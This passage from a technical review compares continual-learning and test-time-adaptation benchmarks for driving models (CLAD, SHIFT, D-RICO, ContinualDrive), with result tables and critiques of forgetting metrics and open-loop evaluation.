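|---|---|---|
| A-GEM (uses stored images to limit forgetting) | 1,000 | 41.6 |
| EWC | 0 | 51.6 |
| ACIL (direct calculation, no balancing) | 0 | 55.0 |
| LwF | 0 | 61.0 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 0 | 66.3 |

ACIL also gives the same classifier as training on all the data at once, yet it scored 11 points lower than the balanced version. Much of what looks like forgetting on CLAD-C may therefore be a failure to learn rare classes well in the first place.

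The 66.3 came from a frozen network with 304 million parameters, about 12 times the competition's limit, and is still slightly below the 68.6 that Graffieti and colleagues reached with a ResNet-50 and stored images. EWC scored 11 points lower here than in the 2023 experiment, so the choice of network and training settings can matter as much as the choice of method.

Energy use is another reason to favour simple methods. *Energy-Efficient Continual Learning for Autonomous Driving* compared several strategies on CLAD-C and found that combining them reduced forgetting further, but that the small gain in accuracy did not justify the extra energy. Simple replay was the best choice, and the study reports a 65.8% improvement over the baseline in its ratio of accuracy to power. A model with half the accuracy and half the power use would have the same ratio, so the measure is only useful for comparing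 models that are already accurate enough.

### CLAD-D: detecting objects in four conditions

In CLAD-D, the model gets the whole image and has to find the objects itself, whereas in CLAD-C they are already marked with boxes. The CLAD-D model trains on four conditions in turn and may go through each condition's images many times. The competition rules let it store 250 images.

CLAD-D scores models at the end of training by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision measures how well the model finds objects of one class without false alarms. CLAD-D averages this over the classes and then over the four conditions.

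*2nd Place Solution for SODA10M Challenge 2021* (Acharya and Kanan, 2021) compared training on the conditions one after another with training on all of them at once. The image counts come from the benchmark's code repository, *CLAD*.

| Condition, in training order | Training images | Validation images | mAP, trained in turn | mAP, trained at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, city streets | 4,470 | 497 | 51.2 | 68.4 |
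| Clear day, highway | 1,329 | 148 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| Night | 1,480 | 165 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| Rainy day | 524 | 59 | 61.8 | 67.3 |
| **Average** | | | **55.4** | **65.6** |

Performance suffered most on city streets, the first condition. But the model also did worse on rain, even though it had just learned that condition and had no chance to forget it. There were only 524 rainy images, so training on the other conditions at the same time probably helps.

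Verwimp and colleagues report that the baseline, plain fine-tuning, scored 59.8 mAP and that the top three of 55 teams scored 74.7, 61.5 and 59.0. The third-placed team was slightly below the baseline.

These figures probably come from the validation images, since Verwimp and colleagues' image counts for testing nearly match the validation counts above. The highway part of that set contains one pedestrian and four cyclists. If all the classes present count equally, finding or missing that one pedestrian could change the overall score by about five points, so the second-placed entry's lead of 1.7 points over the baseline means little. The winners' lead is real, because on the much larger test set they scored 70.8 (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2022, *Technical Report for ICCV 2021 Challenge SSLAD-Track3B*), while Acharya and Kanan's entry scored 55.7.

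### What a better backbone did

The winning team, from the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision, got most of its lead by changing the detector's backbone, which turns an image into features. It replaced ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with a Swin Transformer. It also used distillation, which keeps the model's features for stored images close to those from a copy saved before the latest training.

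| Validation results with the same type of detector | mAP | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 54.3 | 17.5% |
| ResNet-101 with distillation | 58.0 | 14.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 72.7 | 2.9% |
| Swin Transformer with distillation | 73.0 | 1.7% |
| The same, with extra output layers | 75.1 | 0.5% |

The forgetting rate is the share of its earlier score that a model loses, averaged over every condition but the last:

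forgetting rate = average of (score just after learning − final score) / score just after learning

Verwimp and colleagues describe the fall from 14.3 to 1.7 as a change in mAP points, but by this formula the figures are percentages.

Replacing ResNet-101 with the Swin Transformer added 18 points without distillation and 15 with it. Distillation added less than 4 points to ResNet-101 and 0.3 to the Swin Transformer. The extra output layers, which treat night images separately, added another 2 points. The model has to be told each image's condition to choose between these layers, although Verwimp and colleagues say that models do not have this information during testing.

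Less forgetting explains only part of the 18-point gain from the Swin Transformer backbone. If the final scores were about equal across conditions, the forgetting rates would mean that ResNet-101 lost roughly 9 points of its average to forgetting and the Swin Transformer about 2, a difference of about 7 points. The other 11 would come from better detection right after the model learns each condition, which helps any detector, whether or not it learns in sequence.

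This makes it hard to attribute the win to the continual-learning method. Acharya and Kanan's detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone, reached 65.6 when it trained on all the conditions at once. Even a method that lost nothing by training on them in turn would have left that detector well behind the winner. CLAD-D's rules, unlike CLAD-C's, did not limit model size, and the standard Swin Transformer has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-50. The missing control is the winning detector trained on all four conditions at once. Comparing a method's score with that of the same detector trained this way would reveal much more about continual learning than the raw score does.

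### The case against backward transfer

Verwimp and colleagues also object to backward transfer (BWT), because a model can raise its BWT score by doing badly during training. They argue that the aim is to add knowledge to a system that already works, so the best method is one whose accuracy is high throughout, can rise with new data and never drops suddenly.

Li and colleagues' forgetting rates have the same weakness. YOLOv3, an older detector, lost only 3.9% of its earlier scores, while a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone lost 17.8%. Ranking the two by forgetting would put YOLOv3 well ahead, even though its final mAP was lower (44.3 against 54.2).

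CLAD-D does not fully meet this standard either. It scores only the final model, partly to match the usual practice in detection research. If a detector lost most of its ability to find pedestrians after training on the night images and regained it after training on the rainy ones, the temporary loss would not lower its score.

### More conditions and more cameras

Later detection benchmarks cover a wider range of changes. In *RICO*, Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) point out that CLAD-D has only four steps and little variety in cameras, labelling rules or places. Their benchmark, D-RICO, has 15 steps drawn from 14 datasets, which include thermal, fisheye, drone and simulated images. Each step has 2,782 training images, and the model detects people, bicycles and vehicles.

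| D-RICO | Final mAP | Points forgotten | Score on new steps, compared with a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.6 | 19.4 | −0.6 |
| Replay of 1% of earlier data | 40.2 | 8.9 | −0.8 |
| Replay of 10% | 43.1 | 4.4 | −2.2 |
| LDB, the best specialised method | 42.5 | 1.2 | −6.2 |
| A separate model for each step | 49.4 | – | – |

Replaying 10% of earlier data beat all four specialised methods, and even 1% beat three of them. LDB forgot the least but learned new conditions worst, and its final score was lower than with 10% replay. These results fit the pattern that Verwimp and colleagues warned about, but on a much longer sequence.

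The gap of about six points between replay and separate models suggests that forgetting is not the only difficulty. A single model trained on all 15 steps at once reached only 43.8, so one network may struggle to handle thermal, fisheye and ordinary images together. This matters less for a company whose cars all use the same camera, and CLAD-D's narrower changes are closer to the problem it faces.

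Replay remains hard to beat with newer techniques. In *Incremental Object Detection with Prompt based Methods*, Neuwirth-Trapp (2025) tested methods that leave most of a pretrained model unchanged and learn small additional inputs, called prompts, for new conditions. These methods did poorly on their own, and the best results came from combining visual prompts with replay of a small share of earlier data. Researchers are also still using other sequences. *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection* (2026), for example, trains on BDD100K, then on the German-made street dataset Cityscapes, and then on a rainy version of Cityscapes. Because the tests vary, it is difficult to say how much detection methods have improved since the CLAD competition.

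### When the labels arrive

CLAD-C gives the model the right answer for every object as soon as the object arrives. Research on data streams often makes a similar assumption. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a model predicts an answer, receives the true one and learns from it before the next example comes.

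A car company cannot label images that fast. Han and colleagues estimate that a car with five cameras captures 288,000 images in eight hours, and that ten experienced annotators would need about 136 days to draw boxes on all of them. A company would instead have a small selection labelled and wait for the results. Its model would have no night labels on the first night, and it might be day again before they arrived.

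Researchers could test this with the existing data by holding back each period's labels until a later period. They could also let models learn from SODA10M's unlabelled images, an option Verwimp and colleagues left for future work. Some researchers have already used the CLAD-C stream to test adaptation without labels.

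## SHIFT: simulated driving with gradual changes of weather and light

To test whether a model can adapt to dusk or rain during a drive, researchers need recordings in which conditions change, which field data rarely provide. In the large public driving datasets, the longest labelled sequences last 20 to 40 seconds, so the weather hardly changes within one, and annotating every pixel of every frame would cost too much. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses data generated with CARLA, a driving simulator that can change the weather mid-drive and label every pixel automatically. SHIFT is unrelated to Yandex's Shifts, which consists mostly of field data.

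### Three speeds of nightfall

SHIFT contains 4,850 sequences from eight simulated places, totaling more than 70 hours of driving. The virtual car has cameras facing several directions, a depth camera, a laser scanner, and position and motion sensors, all recording ten times a second. The labels support 13 tasks, including detection, tracking, depth estimation and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel).

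In 4,250 of the sequences, each 50 seconds long, the conditions stay fixed. In the other 600, day gradually turns to night, or clear weather to rain, fog or overcast, and then the change reverses. Of these, 500 last 20 seconds, 80 last 200 seconds and 20 last 2,000 seconds, so the same change happens at three speeds. All three are fast, with night falling in ten seconds in the shortest sequences and in about 17 minutes in the longest.

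### What the models lost

Sun and colleagues trained models on clear days only and tested them in the other fixed conditions. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the classes.

| Test condition | Segmentation (mIoU) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
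| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Scores mostly fell further as conditions moved away from a clear day, but segmentation and detection were sensitive to different conditions. Rain lowered the segmentation score by 29 points and the detection score by less than 6, while fog cut the detection score by more than half. This may be because fog hides distant objects, while rain changes how large surfaces such as roads look.

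Night scenes are probably harder for any model, so the 41-point loss in segmentation overstates the effect of unfamiliarity.

### Do simulated drops resemble real ones?

Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with BDD100K, the collection of real driving images mentioned earlier. They trained three detectors and three segmentation models on each dataset, and report that the models ranked similarly and declined in similar ways. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Here the agreement is weaker than they suggest:

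| Calibration error in segmentation | Single model, SHIFT | Single model, BDD100K | Ensemble, SHIFT | Ensemble, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.3% | 9.6% | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Fog | 48.8% | 9.7% | 23.4% | 11.7% |
| Rain | 64.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
| Night | 64.7% | 48.6% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

Model confidence becomes badly misleading at night in both datasets, but in fog and rain it does so only in SHIFT's simulated data. A developer who relied on SHIFT would therefore expect a problem in real rain that BDD100K's real images do not show, although some BDD100K figures may be noisy because the number of images varies widely between conditions.

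Studies with more models give better evidence on rankings. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 segmentation models, all trained on Cityscapes street images, on real photographs of bad conditions and on artificial versions made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Scores on the real and generated images had correlations of 0.85 for night, 0.86 for rain, 0.85 for snow and 0.77 for fog. Scores on real night photographs were less than half as strongly correlated with scores on ordinary Cityscapes images, so the generated images were a much better guide to which model to use after dark.

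Cruder imitations of weather and light are less reliable. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, applied standard image filters to clear photographs. Scores with the snow filter had a correlation of 0.87 with scores in real snow, but the correlation was only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between a brightness filter and real night.

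A high correlation also does not measure the size of the drop. If every model scored 20 points higher in simulated fog than in real fog, the correlation would be perfect even though the simulated scores were far too high. Simulation can therefore help a developer choose between models, once the developer has checked it against real data for that condition, but it cannot show how many pedestrians a car will miss in real fog.

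### Adapting without labels

Simulation is more useful for studying what happens to a model that keeps changing, because researchers control when and how fast the conditions change. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual form of test-time adaptation for a stream of changing data. The model sees each batch of images once and must adapt without being told when conditions change. It normally has no access to its original training data, which rules out ordinary replay. The model can train on its own wrong predictions and make more errors as a result. It can also forget what it learned before deployment, including abilities its developer had tested.

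Sun and colleagues found this forgetting with TENT, a method that adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. As simulated day turned to night, TENT improved segmentation of night scenes, but performance on daytime scenes fell and did not recover when daylight returned. The update size that worked best for night scenes did the most damage to daytime performance, and slower changes needed smaller updates. A developer would have to choose the update size without knowing how quickly the weather will change.

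Developers who can collect unlabelled images beforehand can also adapt the model in stages through intermediate conditions. This raised the night segmentation score from 42.8 without adaptation to 47.3, compared with 45.3 for adapting straight to night. In rain, the score rose from 54.6 to 64.9, but in fog it fell from 62.4 to 57.3.

### How a model teaches itself

Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, use a common design in which one copy of the model, the teacher, makes labels for another, the student. Their version also stores 2,000 labelled images from the original training data, which relaxes the usual rule. For each batch of ten new images, it works as follows:

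1. The teacher estimates the probability of each class for every new image. These estimates are the system's output, and also serve as labels.
2. The program blends each new image with a stored one, and blends their labels in the same proportion. Suppose the teacher thinks an object is 80% likely to be a car and 20% a truck, and the stored image shows a tram. A blend of 70% new and 30% stored gets the label 56% car, 14% truck and 30% tram.
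3. The student trains on the blended images and labels.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

Errors can accumulate through this loop. If the teacher labels dimly lit trams as trucks, the student learns to do the same, the teacher moves towards the student, and its next labels are worse. Averaging slows this down, and the stored images counteract it because their labels are correct.

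The method also changes how the network normalises its inputs. Many earlier methods recompute the averages from each new batch. But ten consecutive images from a road may all show the same lorry, and their average then describes the lorry more than the weather. Sójka and colleagues therefore mix the two sources:

average used = (1 − β) × average from training + β × average from the current batch

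If the training average is 100, the batch average is 60 and β is 0.1, the network uses 96. The program raises β when the incoming data look very different from what the network has been using.

### When adapting is worse than doing nothing

Sójka and colleagues compared methods on artificial corruptions and on two driving streams. For CLAD-C, they trained a model on the first day's objects and let it adapt without labels over the five remaining nights and days. For SHIFT-C, they cropped objects from SHIFT images, trained on clear days and tested on 14 other conditions in turn. SHIFT-C uses the sequences with fixed conditions, so it tests a series of abrupt changes rather than gradual change.

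| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 18.1% | 81.3% | 93.5% |
| New batch averages only | 75.0% | 26.9% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| TENT | 76.7% | 29.2% | 71.5% | 82.7% |
| CoTTA (teacher and student, with some weights reset) | 75.7% | 15.5% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
| RMT (teacher and student, with all the training data) | 83.1% | 30.5% | 75.3% | 95.9% |
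| AR-TTA | 78.8% | 32.0% | 83.7% | 94.8% |

On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, every method beat the unadapted model by a wide margin. On CLAD-C, every earlier method did worse than the unadapted model. On SHIFT-C, every earlier method except RMT also did worse. RMT, which replays the whole training set, beat both the unadapted model and AR-TTA. A developer who chose a method by its results on artificial corruptions could easily have picked one that performs worse on driving data than no adaptation at all.

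The SHIFT-C results suggest two separate causes of lost accuracy. Using new batch averages without any learning lowered accuracy by 8.8 points relative to the unadapted model in the first condition and 7.2 points in the last, so this loss stayed roughly constant. CoTTA's deficit grew from 9.7 to 24.5 points, which is consistent with accumulating errors.

On CLAD-C, adaptation did most of its harm in daylight, when the unadapted model already performed well. CoTTA was slightly better than the unadapted model at night (72.9% against 71.2%) but much worse by day (72.4% against 86.6%). AR-TTA improved on the unadapted model both by day and at night, with most of the gain at night.

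Nearly all of AR-TTA's advantage on CLAD-C came from how it mixes averages. Adding that step to a plain teacher and student raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.8%, and the stored images brought no further gain. The stored images may help with rare classes, since average mean class accuracy (AMCA) rose from 59.6 to 63.1, but that difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Sójka and colleagues made β respond 100 times more strongly on the artificial corruptions than on the driving data, so tuning the method on corrupted images would have given the wrong setting for the driving data.

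### Adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods for detection do beat the unadapted model on average, though not in every condition. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Adaptation*, use a pretrained network to generate settings for small add-on modules from the current image. They tested it on both parts of SHIFT and on Diverse-Weather, a set of street scenes in which the rain and some of the fog are computer-generated:

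| Detection score | SHIFT, fixed conditions | SHIFT, gradual change | Diverse-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.9 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| DUA (updates normalisation only) | 27.3 | 22.5 | – |
| SKIP (add-on modules, updated only when needed) | 39.0 | 21.2 | 29.2 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 39.5 | 22.2 | 30.7 |

DUA had the best score on gradual change and the worst on fixed conditions, so testing it on only one part of SHIFT would be misleading. On Diverse-Weather, the new method helped most in rain at dusk, where the score rose from 29.6 to 35.7, and made no real difference on clear nights. Even without adaptation, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a Swin Transformer raised the score on gradual change from 13.8 to 19.6.

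The best type of method may depend on how bad the weather is. In *CD-Buffer*, Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) found that adding small correcting modules worked better in moderate simulated fog, while switching off the most affected parts of the network worked better in thick fog. Their method combines the two. Abrupt changes of weather do not always cause much forgetting. On a stream of artificial fog, rain and snow, *FIND* (2026) reports that a laser-based detector lost only 0.37 points compared with adapting to each condition separately. Researchers still enter the SHIFT challenge on test-time detection, for which *TTA-DAME* (2025) combines three specialised models.

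*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptation to models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. The method keeps an update only if the updated model, given an earlier frame, predicts the car's present position more accurately than the model did before the update. The car's own movement provides the correct answer, so no annotator is needed.

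Heavy artificial noise on the images raised the UniAD model's path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25. Fang and colleagues report that adaptation recovered an average of 36% of the lost path accuracy across six models. The average is 25% without one model, whose error had risen by only 2 centimetres before adaptation removed almost all of the increase. The program resets the model after each short scene, so these results do not show whether errors would build up over a long drive.

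Evidence from real roads is less encouraging. In *KROMA*, Tian, Nayan and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on K-Radar, a set of field recordings with varied weather, roads and lighting, and found that updating detectors without labels could make them worse. Their own method uses labels and keeps a separate version of the detector for each combination of conditions, to reuse when that combination returns. It beat the strongest competing method by 7.7 points, but it assumes that correct labels arrive during the drive.

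### Simulated images as training data

Simulation can also help when labels are available. In *SimCS*, Alfarra, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a segmentation model on labelled images from Germany, India, the United States and Switzerland, in that order. They used each small batch of real images once, for four training steps. SimCS adds an equal number of simulated images to every batch, from either CARLA or VIPER, a collection made with a video game. Like replay, this exposes the model to conditions missing from the current data, but it requires no stored photographs.

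| Final mIoU over the four real datasets | No simulation | With CARLA | With VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 40.5 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 41.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| Replay of 800 real images | 46.2 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Training on all the real data at once | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

The test images are real, so these gains do not depend on how faithfully the simulator copies a street. Adding VIPER to plain further training raised the score by 5.3 points on the German images, which came first, and by 1.5 points on the Swiss images, which came last and so could not be forgotten. Reduced forgetting therefore probably explains much of the improvement. Simulation also raised the score on Swiss images from 34.9 to 39.0 before the model had trained on any of them.

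Extra computation does not explain the gains. On the Indian images, plain training with twice as many steps scored 39.1, while training with VIPER for the original number of steps scored 43.8. Pretraining on VIPER as well raised the overall score to 46.7, slightly above the score from replaying real images alone. But with eight or more simulated images for each real one, the model did worse on three of the four real datasets than it did with no simulated images.

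## ContinualDrive: testing updates against the planner already in use

Before releasing a retrained driving model, a company needs to know whether the new version drives better than the one in service, and which situations the old version handled but the new one doesn't. Backward transfer (BWT) can't show either, because it is calculated without the version in service.

Li, Mao and colleagues, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and other institutions, released ContinualDrive in November 2026. It tests updates against the planner already in use, which they call the deployed checkpoint. Planners decide where the car goes, whereas CLAD and SHIFT mostly test whether a model recognises what is around the car.

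### Open loop and closed loop

A planner receives the positions of nearby road users, a map and a route, and produces a path for the car to follow. Its inputs are much like those of the vehicle predictors in Shifts, but a planner's mistakes change the situations the car faces next.

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the path a human driver took in the recording, usually by average displacement error (ADE). The car never follows the plan. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car and keeps replanning from wherever its earlier decisions have taken the car, so small errors can build up. The simulator can also check for collisions.

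The two tests can rank the same plans differently. Suppose a human driver passed a parked van with half a metre to spare. A plan that runs one metre closer to the van has an ADE of only about a metre, but it hits the van. A plan that waits behind the van may end up 20 metres from the recorded path without endangering anyone.

ContinualDrive uses nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving with its own simulator. Each 20-second simulation comes in two versions. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does, so a car behind may fail to brake when the planner slows down. In the reactive version, other vehicles use a simple formula to adjust their speed to the gap ahead. The closed-loop results below are from the non-reactive version unless stated otherwise.

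nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1, though some papers multiply it by 100. According to *LiloDriver* (2025), which tests a planner that keeps learning, the score covers traffic rules, similarity to human driving, vehicle dynamics and reaching the goal. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which describes another such planner, breaks its results down into collisions, time to collision, staying on the drivable area, comfort and progress. A serious failure, such as causing a collision, can reduce the score for a scenario to zero.

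Li and colleagues also count how many scenarios a planner passes. To pass, it must cause no collision, stay on the drivable area, travel in the correct direction and make at least 20% of the expected progress. The last condition prevents a planner from passing by standing still.

### Seven groups and four ways to update

The first planner, PlanTF, has about 2 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained its deployed checkpoint on 300,000 scenes from three groups. The second, Diffusion Planner, has 6 million parameters and generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. They started from the weights its developers published.

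They then updated each planner on 413,939 recorded scenes in seven groups, one group at a time. The groups take their names from nuPlan's scenario types, but the names often describe the data badly:

| Group, in forward order | Training scenes | Share carrying the named type |
|---|---|---|
| Starting straight at traffic lights | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Following a lead vehicle | 58,199 | 0.65% |
| High lateral acceleration | 11,282 | 99.2% |
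| Near multiple vehicles | 38,146 | 74.2% |
| Waiting for a pedestrian | 72,811 | 3.7% |
| Pick-up and drop-off | 33,501 | 0% |
| Stationary in traffic | 100,000 | 4.0% |

An eighth group, high-speed driving, appears only in the tests and shows what happens to a skill that none of the updates cover.

The simplest update method, full fine-tuning, changes all the planner's weights. The other three freeze the original weights and train only adapters, small modules inserted between the existing layers. Each adapter compresses a layer's output to 16 numbers, expands it and adds the result to the original output. The weights that do the expanding start at zero, so the planner behaves as before until training begins. Adapters add up to 1.6% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.6% of Diffusion Planner's.

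One method uses adapters alone. Another adds replay, with 512 stored scenes from each completed group. The fourth adds gradient projection, which tries to change the adapters only in ways that do not affect earlier scenes. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ was zero in every earlier scene. Changing w₂ then leaves the layer's output for those scenes unchanged. If training calls for a change of (3, 4) to the two weights, projection removes the first part and applies (0, 4). In general, if g is the proposed change and u is a direction of length 1 that earlier inputs used, then

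projected change = g − (g · u)u

The program repeats this for each protected direction. The protection is incomplete, partly because the program protects at most 16 directions on each side of an adapter and soon reaches that limit. The optimiser also rescales each change after the projection. In one run that Li and colleagues traced, this rescaling put about 10% of the change to one part of the adapters back into the protected directions.

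Each combination of planner and method ran three times, twice in the forward order with different random seeds and once in reverse. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 core runs. The main closed-loop test uses 56 scenarios, eight from each of the seven groups.

### No measurable improvement

None of the 24 runs produced a planner that measurably improved on the deployed checkpoint.

| Final closed-loop score | Forward, first seed | Forward, second seed | Reverse |
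|---|---|---|---|
| **PlanTF, deployed: 0.528** | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 |
| **Diffusion Planner, deployed: 0.823** | | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
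| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 |

Li and colleagues repeatedly resample the test scenarios to calculate a 95% interval for each change from the deployed checkpoint. An update counts as measurably better only if the whole interval is above zero, and as measurably worse only if the whole interval is below it. The 24 runs, each evaluated on closed-loop score and pass rate in two kinds of simulation, give 96 intervals, and none is entirely above zero. Three Diffusion Planner runs ended with higher scores than the deployed checkpoint, but by less than 0.01.

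A test on 56 scenarios could easily miss a small improvement, because it has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true size is about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. Li and colleagues therefore took the final planners from the eight runs that used the first seed and forward order, and tested them on 630 scenarios. Each did worse than its deployed checkpoint on both measures in both kinds of simulation. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, against 0.851 for its deployed checkpoint. These results have no intervals, so the small gaps may be due to chance, but they show no sign of an improvement that the smaller test missed.

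Learning the groups one at a time explains much of the loss. When Li and colleagues trained on all seven groups together, PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 when it learned them in sequence. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 with joint training and 0.318 in sequence. But joint training did not beat the deployed checkpoint either, so forgetting can't be the only reason the updates failed to help.

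A lack of room for improvement does not explain the result either. Diffusion Planner already passed 48 of the 56 scenarios, but PlanTF passed only 32 and still did not improve. PlanTF did learn to imitate the new recordings more closely. In all 12 runs, its open-loop error on a group fell on average when it trained on that group, but this did not make it drive better in simulation.

Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the core runs. They also tried LoRA, another method that trains a small number of added weights. Four of the LoRA runs ended with a higher closed-loop score than the deployed checkpoint, but the largest gain was 0.022, which is far too small to distinguish from no change with 56 scenarios.

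### Why backward transfer misses the loss

For PlanTF, BWT was close to zero even though the updated planners were clearly worse. Splitting the total change into two parts shows why. As before, R(i, j) is the score on group j just after the planner has learned group i, and R(0, j) is the deployed checkpoint's score on group j. The total change for a group is then

R(7, j) − R(0, j) = [R(j, j) − R(0, j)] + [R(7, j) − R(j, j)]

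The first bracket compares the planner that has just learned the group with the deployed checkpoint. Its average over the seven groups is the change at learning. The second bracket is the change that BWT averages over the first six groups. It is zero for the last group, so the seven second brackets add up to 6 × BWT, and dividing by seven gives

final change = change at learning + (6/7) × BWT

For the 12 PlanTF runs together, Li and colleagues report a change at learning of −0.130, a BWT of −0.007 and a final change of −0.135. The formula gives −0.130 − 0.006 = −0.136, which matches the reported final change apart from rounding. Nearly all of the loss came before the point where BWT starts measuring.

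This can happen because training on one group also affects groups the planner has not yet trained on. Suppose the deployed checkpoint scores 0.60 on pedestrian scenes. Earlier updates lower this to 0.45, training on pedestrian scenes raises it to 0.47, and later updates leave it there. BWT shows no loss, though the updated planner scores 0.13 lower than the deployed one. In all 24 core runs, updates lowered the average closed-loop score on groups the planner had not yet trained on, and training on a group usually did not recover the loss.

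Much of PlanTF's loss came from the first update. In the forward order with the first seed, this update accounted for 44% to 93% of the change at learning, depending on the method. It used the traffic-light group, one of the three on which Li and colleagues had first trained PlanTF, so further training made the planner drive worse even though the group was familiar. If they had used the planner after this update as the reference, none of the four methods would have shown a measurable loss.

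Open-loop error followed the pattern researchers expect from forgetting. On the path planned at the start of each scenario, PlanTF's error improved by an average of 1.09 metres at learning, and BWT was −1.23 metres. By the same formula, the final improvement was about 0.04 metres, so the planner lost almost everything it had gained. In closed loop the planner had improved little in the first place, so a researcher who looked only at open-loop error would mistakenly blame forgetting.

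BWT also leaves out a loss on the high-speed group. Replay and projection greatly reduced Diffusion Planner's forgetting on the seven trained groups, but its open-loop error on high-speed scenes rose from 4.7 metres to 7.9 with replay and 7.2 with projection. More than half of that increase came with the first update, before replay or projection had begun. Part of the increase may also have occurred because the published Diffusion Planner weights are a running average over many training steps, while Li and colleagues did not average the weights during their updates.

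### Newly failed scenarios

An average can also hide dangerous changes, because gains in some scenarios offset failures in others. Li and colleagues therefore count both pass-to-fail changes, where the updated planner fails a scenario that the deployed checkpoint passed, and fail-to-pass changes.

| Forward order, first seed | PlanTF: newly failed / newly passed | Diffusion Planner: newly failed / newly passed |
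|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

PlanTF's 12 runs produced 146 new failures and 56 new passes. The deployed checkpoint had passed 32 scenarios, so there were 12 × 32 = 384 chances of a new failure. On average, an updated planner failed 38% of the scenarios that the deployed checkpoint had passed.

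The same runs look stable under BWT, which measures change from the moment of learning. On the groups that count towards BWT, PlanTF lost 116 passes after learning and gained 117, a net gain of one scenario even though the planner's behaviour had changed in 233 cases.

Some of these changes are training noise. Pairs of PlanTF runs that used the same method but different seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the counts with this level of disagreement, which makes sense for deciding whether one method is safer than another. The comparison matters less for a release decision, because a car that newly fails to stop is dangerous even if another seed would have avoided the failure.

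### When open-loop error favours the worse planner

The final planner had a lower open-loop error than the deployed checkpoint on 5,120 recorded scenes in 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs. In closed loop, it had a lower score and a lower pass rate than the deployed checkpoint in all 12 runs, in both kinds of simulation. With replay and the first seed, for example, the open-loop error fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

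The six runs were the two forward runs with replay and all four reverse-order runs. The reverse-order runs ended with the traffic-light group, which was part of PlanTF's original training data.

A company that released every update with a lower open-loop error would therefore have approved six planners that scored worse at driving. It would also have approved six such planners if it had instead judged updates by the path planned at the start of each test scenario. Seven different runs passed at least one of these checks, and three of them were measurably worse in closed loop.

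An update can also worsen open-loop error while improving the closed-loop score. In one PlanTF run with adapters, the last update, on the "stationary" group, increased the open-loop error on the other groups by 1.56 metres but raised their closed-loop score by 0.226. The planner passed 13 more scenarios and still passed all those it had passed before.

Open-loop error is still useful as an easily computed warning of a disastrous update, but it is poor evidence that an update has improved on the planner in service. Across the PlanTF runs, changes in open-loop error and closed-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.77, so runs that did badly on one usually did badly on the other. For Diffusion Planner the correlation was 0.78, but it fell to 0.29 without the four runs in which the planner's performance collapsed.

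### The group that made one planner collapse

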